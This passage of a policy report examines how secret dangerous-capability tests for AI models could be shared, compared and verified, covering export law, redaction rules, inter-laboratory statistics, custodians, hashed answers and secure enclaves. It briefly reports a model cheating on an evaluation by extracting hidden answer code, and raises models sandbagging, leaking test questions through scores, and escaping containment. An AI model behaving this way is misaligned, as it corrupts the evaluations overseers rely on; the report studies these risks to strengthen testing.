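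The 2022 rule let participants share certain information with these organisations without a licence if they were developing a standard they intended to publish. It covered technology subject to the lightest controls and some encryption technology. It would probably not cover a restricted annex, because the members don't intend to publish the annex and because technology for producing listed pathogens is subject to stricter controls than the rule allowed. It would presumably cover a public text on sample sizes and scoring, even if restricted Chinese companies took part.

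The US controls cover some technology for developing software that gets past a computer's defences ("intrusion software"), but they exclude the exchange of information needed to report and repair a security flaw. A tester who discovers a real flaw can therefore report it to the software's maker in another country. A library of working attacks for testing AI models serves a different purpose, so it may well need a licence.

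In Europe, publishing research can require government permission. When Ron Fouchier wanted to publish his H5N1 bird flu research in 2012, the Dutch government required him to get an export licence before sending the manuscript to *Science* in the United States. His institution applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the licence had been necessary because the paper's findings were not yet in the public domain and the work did not count as basic scientific research. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so whether such a paper needs a licence remains an open question. A European committee that planned to send a new biological test method to its members abroad would have reason to ask its government first, even if it intended to publish the whole method.

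### Redaction under California and EU rules

Recent AI laws don't require developers to publish everything about their tests, but they differ on who should see the unpublished details. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The framework must also explain how the company incorporates national and international standards, so a consensus standard on capability evaluations would have some legal effect in California as soon as it was published.

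The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires a detailed report on each of the most capable models.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the public sees | The framework and a summary of risk assessments and their results, with redactions | Summaries of the framework and model report, where publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks |
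| What a developer may remove | Whatever it must remove to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| Who receives the unredacted version | Nobody automatically; the developer must keep the redacted information for five years | The EU's AI Office, except for anything that national security law requires the developer to remove |

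SB 53 requires a developer to describe what kind of information it has redacted and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. For the dangerous 300-question test, a reader might learn that the company had removed "sample questions, for public safety". The state's emergency services office receives confidential summaries of risks from models that companies use internally, but not unredacted versions of the public documents. California's attorney general enforces the law and could presumably demand the hidden text in an investigation. Otherwise, the law doesn't require anyone independent to read that text, though a standard could require an attestation that someone had.

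The AI Office sees much more, because the Code calls for at least five random samples of the testers' inputs and the model's replies from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. For the 300-question test, the minimum would be five real questions and the model's answers. That is too few to judge the whole test, but enough to reveal that it is far too easy or tests the wrong thing. The samples also become documents held by an EU institution, so a member of the public could request them, and the Commission would need an exception such as public security to refuse.

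The exception for national security law could leave gaps in reporting on the most serious risks. If an American developer's model underwent a classified test for nuclear risks, the company might have to remove nearly everything about the test from its report to the EU's AI Office. The Office would learn that a test had taken place and perhaps whether the model passed, while CAISI held the details. Neither the Code nor SB 53 gives the Office a right to obtain those details from the US government.

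Both sets of rules also assume that the developer has the information it is redacting. Under a reference-only standard, the custodian may never show the developer the questions. The developer could then publish everything it had and still tell readers very little, and it would have nothing to keep for the required five years. The standard would therefore have to make the custodian keep the questions and the records of each run for at least five years, and state which authorities may inspect them.

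## How secrecy makes results harder to compare

A regulator that receives a score of 52% from one laboratory and 58% from another needs to know whether the models differ or only the tests do. Secrecy makes this harder to find out because the laboratories may use different hidden questions without knowing which set is more difficult, and outsiders can't check either set for mistakes. But laboratories also get different results on public tests, so secrecy is only part of the problem.

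### What has to match

Raw scores from two laboratories are comparable if both used the same questions, elicitation, tools and scoring rule, or versions similar enough that the differences hardly matter. To compare conclusions, such as "ruled out", the laboratories also need the same human baseline and threshold.

A model's score can depend heavily on the choice of questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two unnamed open models on two public sets of hacking puzzles, Intercode and Cybench. The better model solved about 67% of the Intercode puzzles and about 10% of the Cybench puzzles. Readers who saw only the 67% figure, without the name of the puzzle set, would learn very little about the model.

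Testing models with identical settings can still put some at a disadvantage. When the testers raised the "temperature", which controls how random a model's replies are, from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on Intercode fell by 39%, while the other model's results changed little. (The report's summary attributes the decline to the wrong model, judging by its detailed results.) A standard that fixed one temperature might therefore understate what some models can do. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect, so a committee needn't control every detail equally tightly.

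Differences between graders also make results harder to compare. In another part of the same exercise, which covered fraud and leaks of personal information, two AI models graded the results alongside human annotators. One model's grades differed from the humans' on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Two laboratories using different graders could therefore report quite different scores for the same replies.

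Even if every test question were published and the scores matched, developers might draw different conclusions from them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published frameworks of 12 developers. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words with no measurable meaning, such as "severe".

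### Large differences from harmless details

Some of the largest known differences come from details that a standard could print without helping an attacker. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

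| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same attempts. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, but it could still explain how it arrived at each number.

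The 300-question test would need a similar rule because it allows web search. If a model found a leaked copy of the answer key online, one laboratory might count its answers as correct and another might discard them. A committee could settle this in one public sentence. The committee would also have to standardise the instructions, since METR believes their exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

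The set-up around a model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. An alternative set-up preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features designed by the model's developer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for both:

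| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Developer's features switched on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different levels of effort. With both at maximum effort, the gap is still 36 points. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the set-up that gives higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of the newer model confirm that the settings matter.

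Readers can easily miss such a difference. Press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the standard set-up. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by TNW, says that the outlet's launch coverage made the same comparison without explaining that the set-ups differed.

The best set-up for a weapons-related test depends on its purpose. An attacker would presumably use whatever works best, so a laboratory that wants to rule out a capability should switch on the developer's features. A plain set-up may be fairer for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize now reports and labels results from both set-ups, and a standard could require the same. The features are ordinary product settings, so publishing them avoids the disagreement over hazardous elicitation methods.

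### Adding up the errors

Laboratories that measure the fat in milk or the strength of steel also disagree with one another. ISO 5725, a standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, treats each result as the sum of three parts: the average that all laboratories would get, an error peculiar to one laboratory, and a random error that changes each time that laboratory repeats the test. If the errors are independent, their variances add up:

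σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²

Here σ_R, known as reproducibility, is the standard deviation of results from different laboratories. Its between-laboratory part is σ_L, and its within-laboratory part, known as repeatability, is σ_r.

Suppose that two laboratories each draw 300 questions at random from the same large secret pool and test the same model. It would answer 44% of the whole pool correctly. All the figures in this example are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model always answers a given question in the same way. The within-laboratory error then comes entirely from the draw of questions:

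σ_r = √(0.44 × 0.56/300) = 2.9 percentage points

The difference between two results has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single result, so in 95% of cases the difference will be less than 1.96 × √2 × 2.9, or about 8 points. If the laboratories' methods also differ, with a between-laboratory standard deviation of 5 points, the total standard deviation of each result is √(5² + 2.9²) = 5.8 points, and the 95% limit on the difference doubles to about 16 points. One laboratory could report 36% and the other 52% for the same model without either having done anything unusual.

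Differences between laboratories can change whether a model passes. The earlier score of 52% passed because its 95% interval ended at 58%, below the 60% baseline. If the interval also accounts for those differences, it extends to 63%, and the developer can no longer rule the capability out.

A committee could ignore those differences and keep passing scores up to about 54%. But then a model whose true score is 60% would have about a 16% chance of passing at a randomly chosen laboratory, compared with 2% if the laboratories' methods were identical. Alternatively, the committee could lower the limit to just under 49%. That would keep the risk of passing the dangerous model near 2%, but a model with a true score of 44% would fail about one time in five. (Both calculations treat the 60% baseline as exact, which it isn't.)

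Real models also vary from one run to the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and reports that AI agents frequently get different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, two models attempted each of Intercode's 79 puzzles ten times. One model had a mix of successes and failures on 45 puzzles, and the other on 39. Repeated runs reduce this error, and a laboratory can measure it alone, but laboratories can find the between-laboratory error only by comparing results.

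### What joint tests have found

Government institutes have made such comparisons with harmless public questions. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. SQuAD uses an F1 score, which combines two measures of accuracy.

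| Institute | GSM8K at first | GSM8K after checking | SQuAD 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples. To find out why their scores still differed, the institutes shared code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted answers from the replies and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Correcting these details raised Singapore's score by more than 6 points.

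The institutes wanted to see how prompts affected the results, so the SQuAD differences were partly deliberate. Britain and Singapore used basic instructions. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent longer improving its prompts, which probably explains much of its lead. A single score from one institute would have seemed more precise than it was, although none of the three is simply wrong.

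The three SQuAD scores have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, so the 5 points in the invented example are plausible. For GSM8K, the standard deviation fell from 3.4 points to 0.9 after checking. Three laboratories are too few for a reliable estimate, and these tests are much simpler than a biological one. Still, the exercise shows that laboratories can disagree by this much even when they all have the questions, and that cooperation can remove most of the disagreement.

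Later exercises were more complicated. The second covered ten languages, and Korea AISI lists subjective scoring and imperfect translation among the exercise's problems. The cyber part of the third mainly examined how settings affected scores, not how far the institutes' results differed.

Institutes have also worked together on subjects closer to weapons. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) assessed the biological, cyber and software capabilities of OpenAI's o1 before its release, and UK AISI later assessed Kimi K3's cyber capabilities with CAISI. But a joint assessment doesn't show how much two laboratories' results would differ if each ran the same test separately, and no institute appears to have published that difference for a secret weapons-related test.

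### Accuracy on these questions or on all such questions

A score of 52% on a 300-question test can describe performance on those questions alone or estimate performance on all similar questions, and the two need different margins of error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

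Suppose a custodian gives two models the same 300 questions, with five runs each, and they score 52% and 55%. Because the set of questions is fixed, the only source of error in benchmark accuracy is variation between runs. If each model were guessing between a right and a wrong answer on half the questions, chance would produce a difference of more than about 2.5 points only 5% of the time. The custodian could therefore say with some confidence that the second model is better at these 300 questions.

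The higher-scoring model may not be better at laboratory troubleshooting in general, and the order might change with another 300 questions. The margin of error on the difference in generalized accuracy could be as large as 8 points, although it would be smaller if the models tend to miss the same questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

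Regulators mostly need generalized accuracy, since an attacker won't be limited to the questions in the test. But the usual margin of error is valid only if the questions resemble a random sample from a wider population, and test writers often choose them deliberately to cover the obstacles they consider most important. Publishing the questions lets critics dispute that choice. When the questions are secret, critics can still calculate the margin of error, but they don't know what population it refers to.

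Keller and colleagues recommend a type of statistical model that estimates both each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. They tried it on 22 AI models and three public benchmarks. It often gave more precise results than simple averages, though it relies on more assumptions.

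One of the benchmarks was GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The difficulty labels its human writers chose were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models. A public standard might require every country to write 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard questions, but the resulting secret tests could still differ considerably in difficulty for a model.

### Linking two secret question sets

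Examination boards face a similar problem when candidates sit different versions of an exam. They use a method called equating to convert scores from one version to the other. If the same group of models took both secret tests, the linear formula would be

*y* = *M*₂ + (*S*₂/*S*₁) × (*x* − *M*₁)

where *x* is a score on test 1, *y* is the equivalent score on test 2, and *M* and *S* are the average and standard deviation on each test. A score one standard deviation above average on test 1 becomes a score one standard deviation above average on test 2.

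Two governments that won't exchange questions may not want to test the same models either. They can still link their tests if each also gives its models the harmless yeast questions. They convert a score on test 1 to the yeast scale, using results from country 1, and then convert the yeast score to test 2, using results from country 2. Here are some invented results:

| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
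| Average on its secret questions | 50% | 58% |
| Standard deviation on its secret questions | 12 points | 15 points |
| Average on the yeast questions | 60% | 64% |
| Standard deviation on the yeast questions | 10 points | 10 points |

Suppose country 1 passes models that score below 54%. On the yeast scale, this limit is 60 + (10/12) × (54 − 50) = 63.3%. On country 2's test, it becomes 58 + (15/10) × (63.3 − 64) = 57%. A model that scores 56% on country 2's test would therefore pass by country 1's standard, even though its score is above 54%. Each government has to publish only four numbers and none of its secret questions.

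The method fails if the yeast questions and the secret questions measure different abilities. For example, if one country's models had unlearned facts about weapons but not about yeast, its secret test would look harder than it is. Equating also can't make tests on different subjects equivalent. If country 1 asks about growing a pathogen and country 2 about obtaining one, the formula will still convert scores between the tests, but a safe result on one won't imply a safe result on the other.

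The shared questions can also become less useful over time. If models in one country have memorised the yeast answers, the effect is the same. The yeast questions also can't link the results once nearly every model scores 98% on them, and a straight line may fit badly near 0% or 100%.

There are also few frontier models. With eight models, the estimate of a standard deviation is typically wrong by about a quarter. Country 2's 15 points could easily be 11 or 19, which would matter a lot for a model far from the average. Governments could add older and smaller models to get more data, but the tests might be related differently in those models than in the newest ones.

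Finally, both laboratories must get the same yeast score from the same model. Otherwise, poor elicitation in one country will look like weaker models when the formula is applied. The laboratories can check this by exchanging results for a few models that anyone can download, which would be a small version of the proficiency tests that other laboratories take.

### How much of the loss comes from secrecy

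The invented example with a true score of 44% also shows how much shared questions and shared methods would help. In 95% of cases, two laboratories' scores should differ by no more than the amounts below.

| | Same 300 questions | Separate draws from one pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical methods | 0 points | 8 points |
| Methods differ by a standard deviation of 5 points | 14 points | 16 points |

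Giving both laboratories the same questions would reduce the expected difference from 16 points to 14. Using identical methods would reduce it to 8, even with different questions. So in this example, most of the disagreement comes from methods, and the laboratories could remove that part without sharing anything dangerous.

Secrecy matters more if each country writes its own questions instead of drawing them from a common pool. If the average difficulty of these sets varies by another 5 points, the expected difference rises to about 21 points. Improving the methods would reduce it only to 16, because the countries would still be using tests of unequal difficulty. If the questions were harmless, the countries could agree on one set.

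Secrecy also makes immature methods harder to improve. The three institutes found the errors in their GSM8K results by reading one another's logs, which they could not have done if each had used its own classified questions. They might have caught the same errors with questions about yeast, since software that cuts off long replies about yeast will probably also cut off long replies about anthrax.

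Some faults are in individual questions, and only people who can see those questions will find them. One Intercode puzzle told the models to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle required a download that the isolated test computer couldn't make, and both models failed it every time. Seah and colleagues searched the transcripts for keywords that were signs of such problems and found them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A keyword search is crude, and the puzzles were often still solvable, but faults that affect models so unequally could change which one looks more capable.

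Harmless practice questions also can't show how a model behaves when it recognises a dangerous subject. Two laboratories might get the same scores on questions about yeast but different scores on questions about weapons because one received a version of the model that still refuses some requests. Published refusal counts would show this difference.

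## Running one shared test without disclosing it

Governments wouldn't have to convert scores between separate secret tests if they could all rely on the same one. But every laboratory that receives a dangerous test is another place it could leak from. One solution is for a single custodian to run the test for everyone. Others use cryptography to let people run a test without being able to read all of it.

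### A custodian that runs every test

In the simplest version, developers send their models to the custodian, which asks the 300 questions and publishes the scores. The questions and answer key never leave the custodian's computers. Because one team tests every model the same way, differences between laboratories can't affect the ranking.

NIST (2026) launched a programme of this kind in July, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which is run by a part of the institute other than CAISI. Data providers contribute unpublished datasets, each with a task, and model providers submit models. The public sees each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty, but not the data. Keeping the data private prevents contamination and allows the use of data whose owners don't want to release it.

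The first tasks are unrelated to weapons. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), 10,000 on human genetic variants and 3,000 on recognising public emergencies in images. At launch, the programme had results for only one example model, so it hasn't yet shown that it can attract leading developers.

It's also unclear whether NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* programme could protect a dangerous test. AITE promises to treat submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that isn't classified. But its road map lists adequate security for such data as a feature of the finished system, which NIST will build in four phases.

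Under AITE's rules, NIST posts the results of every system submitted, so a developer can't try many versions and publish only the best result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer that tested 27 private versions on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. AITE's rule would suit a weapons test well, because developers would be tempted to publish only their lowest score.

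The custodian holds both the models and the test questions, so developers and the owners of the questions have to trust it. A thief who broke in could steal both. If a developer refuses to hand over its model, the custodian has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where staff could read them. The developer can promise not to keep a record of the questions, but the custodian can't easily verify that it kept the promise.

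### Practice prompts and hidden prompts

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, uses a partly public test called AILuminate. Developers can study a set of practice prompts, while a separate hidden set protects the official result from contamination. MLCommons reports more than 24,000 prompts in total and has released 1,200 of the practice prompts for anyone to download. It could also look for contamination by comparing scores on the two sets, as SecureBio does.

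The benchmark's paper, *AILuminate*, lists 12 hazard categories, including "indiscriminate weapons". However, the benchmark tests how a model responds to hazardous requests, not its maximum capability. A model that could answer 90% of the dangerous questions but always refuses could get an excellent grade from AILuminate and fail a capability evaluation, while one that has little dangerous knowledge but tries to help could get a poor grade and pass the evaluation.

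The grades are also relative to a reference group of available models. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade means that a system seems no riskier than that group, not that it is free of risk. Other AI models do the grading, and MLCommons warns that their mistakes and the choice of prompts cause considerable variance. A weapons-related standard could copy the split between practice and hidden prompts, but would need a different scoring rule.

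### Checking laboratories with identical samples

A single custodian may not have the staff to test every model, and governments may prefer to use their own laboratories. The custodian then needs to know whether those laboratories test properly. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends every laboratory the same samples, without revealing what they contain, and grades their reports.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning these weapons, uses such tests to choose laboratories for its investigations. The laboratories receive six samples and have 15 days to identify any relevant chemicals, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. For the 58th test, which ended in March 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped to evaluate the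 reports. OPCW (2026) gives the results of the 25 other laboratories that took part for a grade:

| Grade | Chemicals identified with sufficient evidence | Laboratories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | All seven | 12 |
| B | Six | 8 |
| C | More than it missed | 3 |
| D | Fewer than half | 2 |

The laboratories named 170 of a possible 175 chemicals but supplied sufficient data for only 147. One laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because its data didn't adequately support any of them. AI laboratories could face the same rule, under which a correct score wouldn't count unless the run records supported it.

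To qualify for investigations, a laboratory needs three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three tests, as well as outside accreditation. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, four of them temporarily suspended. The rule is strict. If a laboratory has a 95% chance of getting each chemical right, and these chances are independent, it will get an A 70% of the time and a B 26% of the time. The chance that it meets the rule over three tests is

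0.70³ + 3 × 0.70² × 0.26 = 72%.

At 99% per chemical, the chance rises to 98%. A committee that wanted a similar rule would have to decide how often it was willing to suspend a fairly good AI laboratory.

For an AI test, the equivalent of a prepared sample would be a model with known abilities. The custodian could train a small model to solve seven kinds of harmless puzzle, make it hide some of these abilities unless the tester used the right prompts or tools, and send it to every laboratory. A laboratory that found all seven would show that it was good at elicitation without seeing a dangerous question. But deliberately hidden abilities may be easier or harder to find than those a model acquires in ordinary training.

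Laboratories from the United States, China, Russia and Iran all got A's in the 58th test, so rival governments can accept a common organiser even in a field related to weapons. But a treaty gives that organiser its authority, and no such treaty covers AI tests. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that any laboratory in a member country can try to qualify, and that the organisation pairs laboratories for training and mentoring. A similar programme would help AI laboratories in countries that would otherwise struggle to meet a custodian's requirements.

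The organiser and its assistants have to keep the contents secret only until the test ends. The organiser can then publish them, since the next test uses new samples and the names alone would hardly help an attacker. The custodian of a dangerous question set couldn't publish the questions after a test.

A good grade shows what a laboratory can do when it knows it is being tested. A British government scientist quoted in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* describes long hours and weekend work during the 15 days. Routine tests may get less care. New programmes also take a long time to establish. The OPCW began exercises on biological toxins in 2016, but its latest toxin test was still a voluntary trial (OPCW, 2026).

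### Publishing only scrambled answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a test that anyone could run without a custodian. It would publish the questions but hide the answers with a hash function, which easily turns any text into a code of fixed length. There's no practical way to calculate the text from the code. Websites store passwords in this form so that a thief can't simply read them.

Several experts would each write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor would then send each expert the others' questions, collect a second round of hashed answers, and compare the hashes to keep only the questions on which enough experts agreed. The auditor could do this without reading any answers. After publication, a developer would hash its model's answers and count how many hashes matched.

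The codes match only if the answers are identical. "Lack of oxygen" and "not enough oxygen" produce completely different codes, although either might explain why a yeast culture stopped growing. So the method can't mark the written replies in the 300-question test. It needs questions with one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical.

Short answers, however, are often easy to guess. An attacker can hash every plausible answer and see which code matches. To slow this down, Bricman suggests a deliberately demanding hash function that takes about a minute per answer on one core of an ordinary processor. Adding the question to each answer before hashing also means that an attacker can't prepare a single table of codes for the whole test. The attacker would still need no more than the following time to find one answer:

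| Type of answer | Possible answers | Time on one processor core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes |
| One of four options | 4 | 4 minutes |
| Any combination of ten statements | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| A name from a list of 10,000 | 10,000 | 7 days |
| 16 random letters | 4 × 10²² | 8 × 10¹⁶ years |

Someone with 1,000 cores could search the list of 10,000 names in ten minutes. Making the function slower would also slow down honest testers, who would already need 25 hours on one core to check five runs of 300 questions.

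An AI model makes guessing easier still. A model that gives the right answer once in 100 attempts would normally be of little use to an attacker who couldn't tell which attempt was right. With the published code, the attacker could check all 100 in less than two hours. Bricman acknowledges this problem but argues that the method only has to make the search take more resources than other ways of getting the information.

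The last row of the table is more encouraging for hacking puzzles, where the answer is often a random string the tester has hidden on a computer. Nobody could guess the string, so a standard could print the string's code, and any laboratory could use it to check whether a model had found the answer. The puzzle would still have to be harmless, and its solution could later appear in training data.

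Hashing doesn't hide the questions either, because the model has to read them. Attackers would still learn which obstacles the experts considered important, and the codes might make them more curious about the answers. Bricman considers adding decoys, but these make the score less informative. If only 10% of the questions concern serious hazards, a model could score 90% and miss all of those. Another idea is to encrypt later questions with the answers to earlier ones, but a model that failed an early question might then be unable to read later ones it could have answered.

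The developer also grades its own model's answers, so outsiders can't tell whether it reported the real score. Hashing doesn't stop a model from deliberately giving wrong answers.

### Hiding the model and the test in secure hardware

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognise its signature. When the enclave starts, the chip signs a fingerprint of the software that it has loaded. (Engineers call this attestation too, but a chip's signature doesn't mean that an expert has found the test adequate.)

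To test an AI model, the developer supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the questions. Both check the fingerprint and approve each other's code. The enclave then runs the test and releases the result to the party they agreed on. Either side can hide secret parts of its code if other software confirms that those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested the model with AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before, covering chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber hazards among other subjects. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts on harmful content. The software came from OpenMined,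 a non-profit that had tried out the method with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024, using only public material.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or replies. Trask and colleagues, who come from Google and its partners, are more cautious in their technical report. Some of Google's code was too difficult to replace with open-source versions, so the evaluators couldn't inspect everything, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce every part of the software, and the evaluators relied on Google's services to verify the chip's signature.

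An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In the pilot, Google owned the model, provided the cloud computer and helped to confirm that the enclave was secure, so AVERI was to some extent trusting Google not to read the prompts. An independent cloud company would have made the arrangement more convincing. Trask and colleagues don't publish any scores, so the pilot shows that the procedure can run, but not how safe Gemini is.

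The pilot used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips to hold the parameters, and more memory to run. Trask and colleagues plan to connect many chips securely. They estimate that enclaves add less than 5% to the computing work, and found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle.

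An evaluator also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one people will use. A Microsoft service described in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lets outsiders check which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could verify that a test had used the right model. Even if the questions are hidden, a developer could train its model to do badly on the whole subject. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outside evaluators need to examine models' internal workings. This might help them detect such training, and an enclave could run the analysis if the developer approved the code.

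CAISI has taken an interest in these methods and signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the agreement will help to develop voluntary standards and best practices. The announcement mentions national security as one reason for keeping tests confidential, but its example of what to measure is AI's effect on productivity. As of early October, neither organisation appears to have published a method or a test result from the agreement. OpenMined's account of the Gemini pilots doesn't mention CAISI.

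### Proving that a test took place

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the secure chip. It lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing all the data used in it. The developer would first publish a fingerprint of the model. It would then run the test and publish a proof that a model with that fingerprint, given the stated questions, matched 156 of the 300 hashed answers. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the model.

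Bricman described this as speculative in 2023, and no developer appears to have published such a proof for a weapons-related test since then. A proof would stop a developer from inventing a score, but not from running the test 20 times and proving only the lowest-scoring run. To prevent that, the standard would have to specify the number of runs and the model's settings in advance. A proof also can't show that the questions were relevant, that the answer key was right or that the testers had tried hard enough.

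In Bricman's version, the developer can read the questions. The custodian would need an enclave or more complicated cryptography to keep them secret as well.

### What the results can reveal

Even a perfectly sealed test has to release some result, but a total score reveals very little about the questions. A 300-question test has 301 possible scores, so one score can carry about 8 bits, or roughly one typed character. A developer that secretly built its model to leak the questions through its score would therefore learn almost nothing from one test. But a hundred retests could leak about a hundred characters, enough for a short question, so the custodian should limit the number of attempts.

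Transcripts are much riskier, because a model often repeats the question in its reply and a correct reply may contain the dangerous answer. But somebody has to read them to discover whether the software cut off long replies or a question was impossible to answer. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the replies. This kept the material from Google, but with this arrangement a developer would have to trust the evaluator's marks.

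Scores can also reveal the answers to someone who knows the questions and can submit answers repeatedly. As Bricman points out, such a person can change one answer and see whether the total goes up or down. With four options per question, finding each correct answer takes at most two changes, or 600 for the whole 300-question test. A custodian could hide most single changes by rounding scores to the nearest 5%, but then models that scored 48% and 52% would both get 50%.

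### Tests that need people or a laboratory

Much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from tests that a computer can't run alone. Here is how the main kinds would fit the arrangements, with every entry an inference:

| Kind of test | Custodian | Hashed answers | Secure enclave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions | Suitable | Too easy to guess | Suitable |
| Written answers | Suitable | Can't allow for different wording | Suitable with an automated grader; human graders have to read the replies |
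| Hacking puzzles with a random string as the answer | Suitable | Suitable if the puzzle is harmless | Possible, but may need many connected machines |
| Expert probing | Suitable | Unsuitable | Hides the experts' prompts from the developer, but the experts see everything |
| Uplift study in a laboratory | Suitable | Unsuitable | Protects only the conversations with the model |

Volunteers in an uplift study have to know what they are supposed to produce, and their supervisors see them try. Encryption cannot stop a participant from describing the task afterwards, so the custodian would have to rely on background checks and confidentiality agreements, or use a harmless substitute as Hong and colleagues did.

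A custodian can at least combine human and automated tests. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications for several levels of testing, including red teaming. The scenarios were harmless, such as planning meals.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help contain a model during a cyber test, because if the model altered its surroundings, the fingerprint would no longer match and the system would halt. This may be too optimistic, since by their own account the chip measures each layer of software as it loads, and so might miss later changes. A laboratory would still need the ordinary precautions against escape, especially after the break-in at Hugging Face.

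### When the custodian is wrong or foreign

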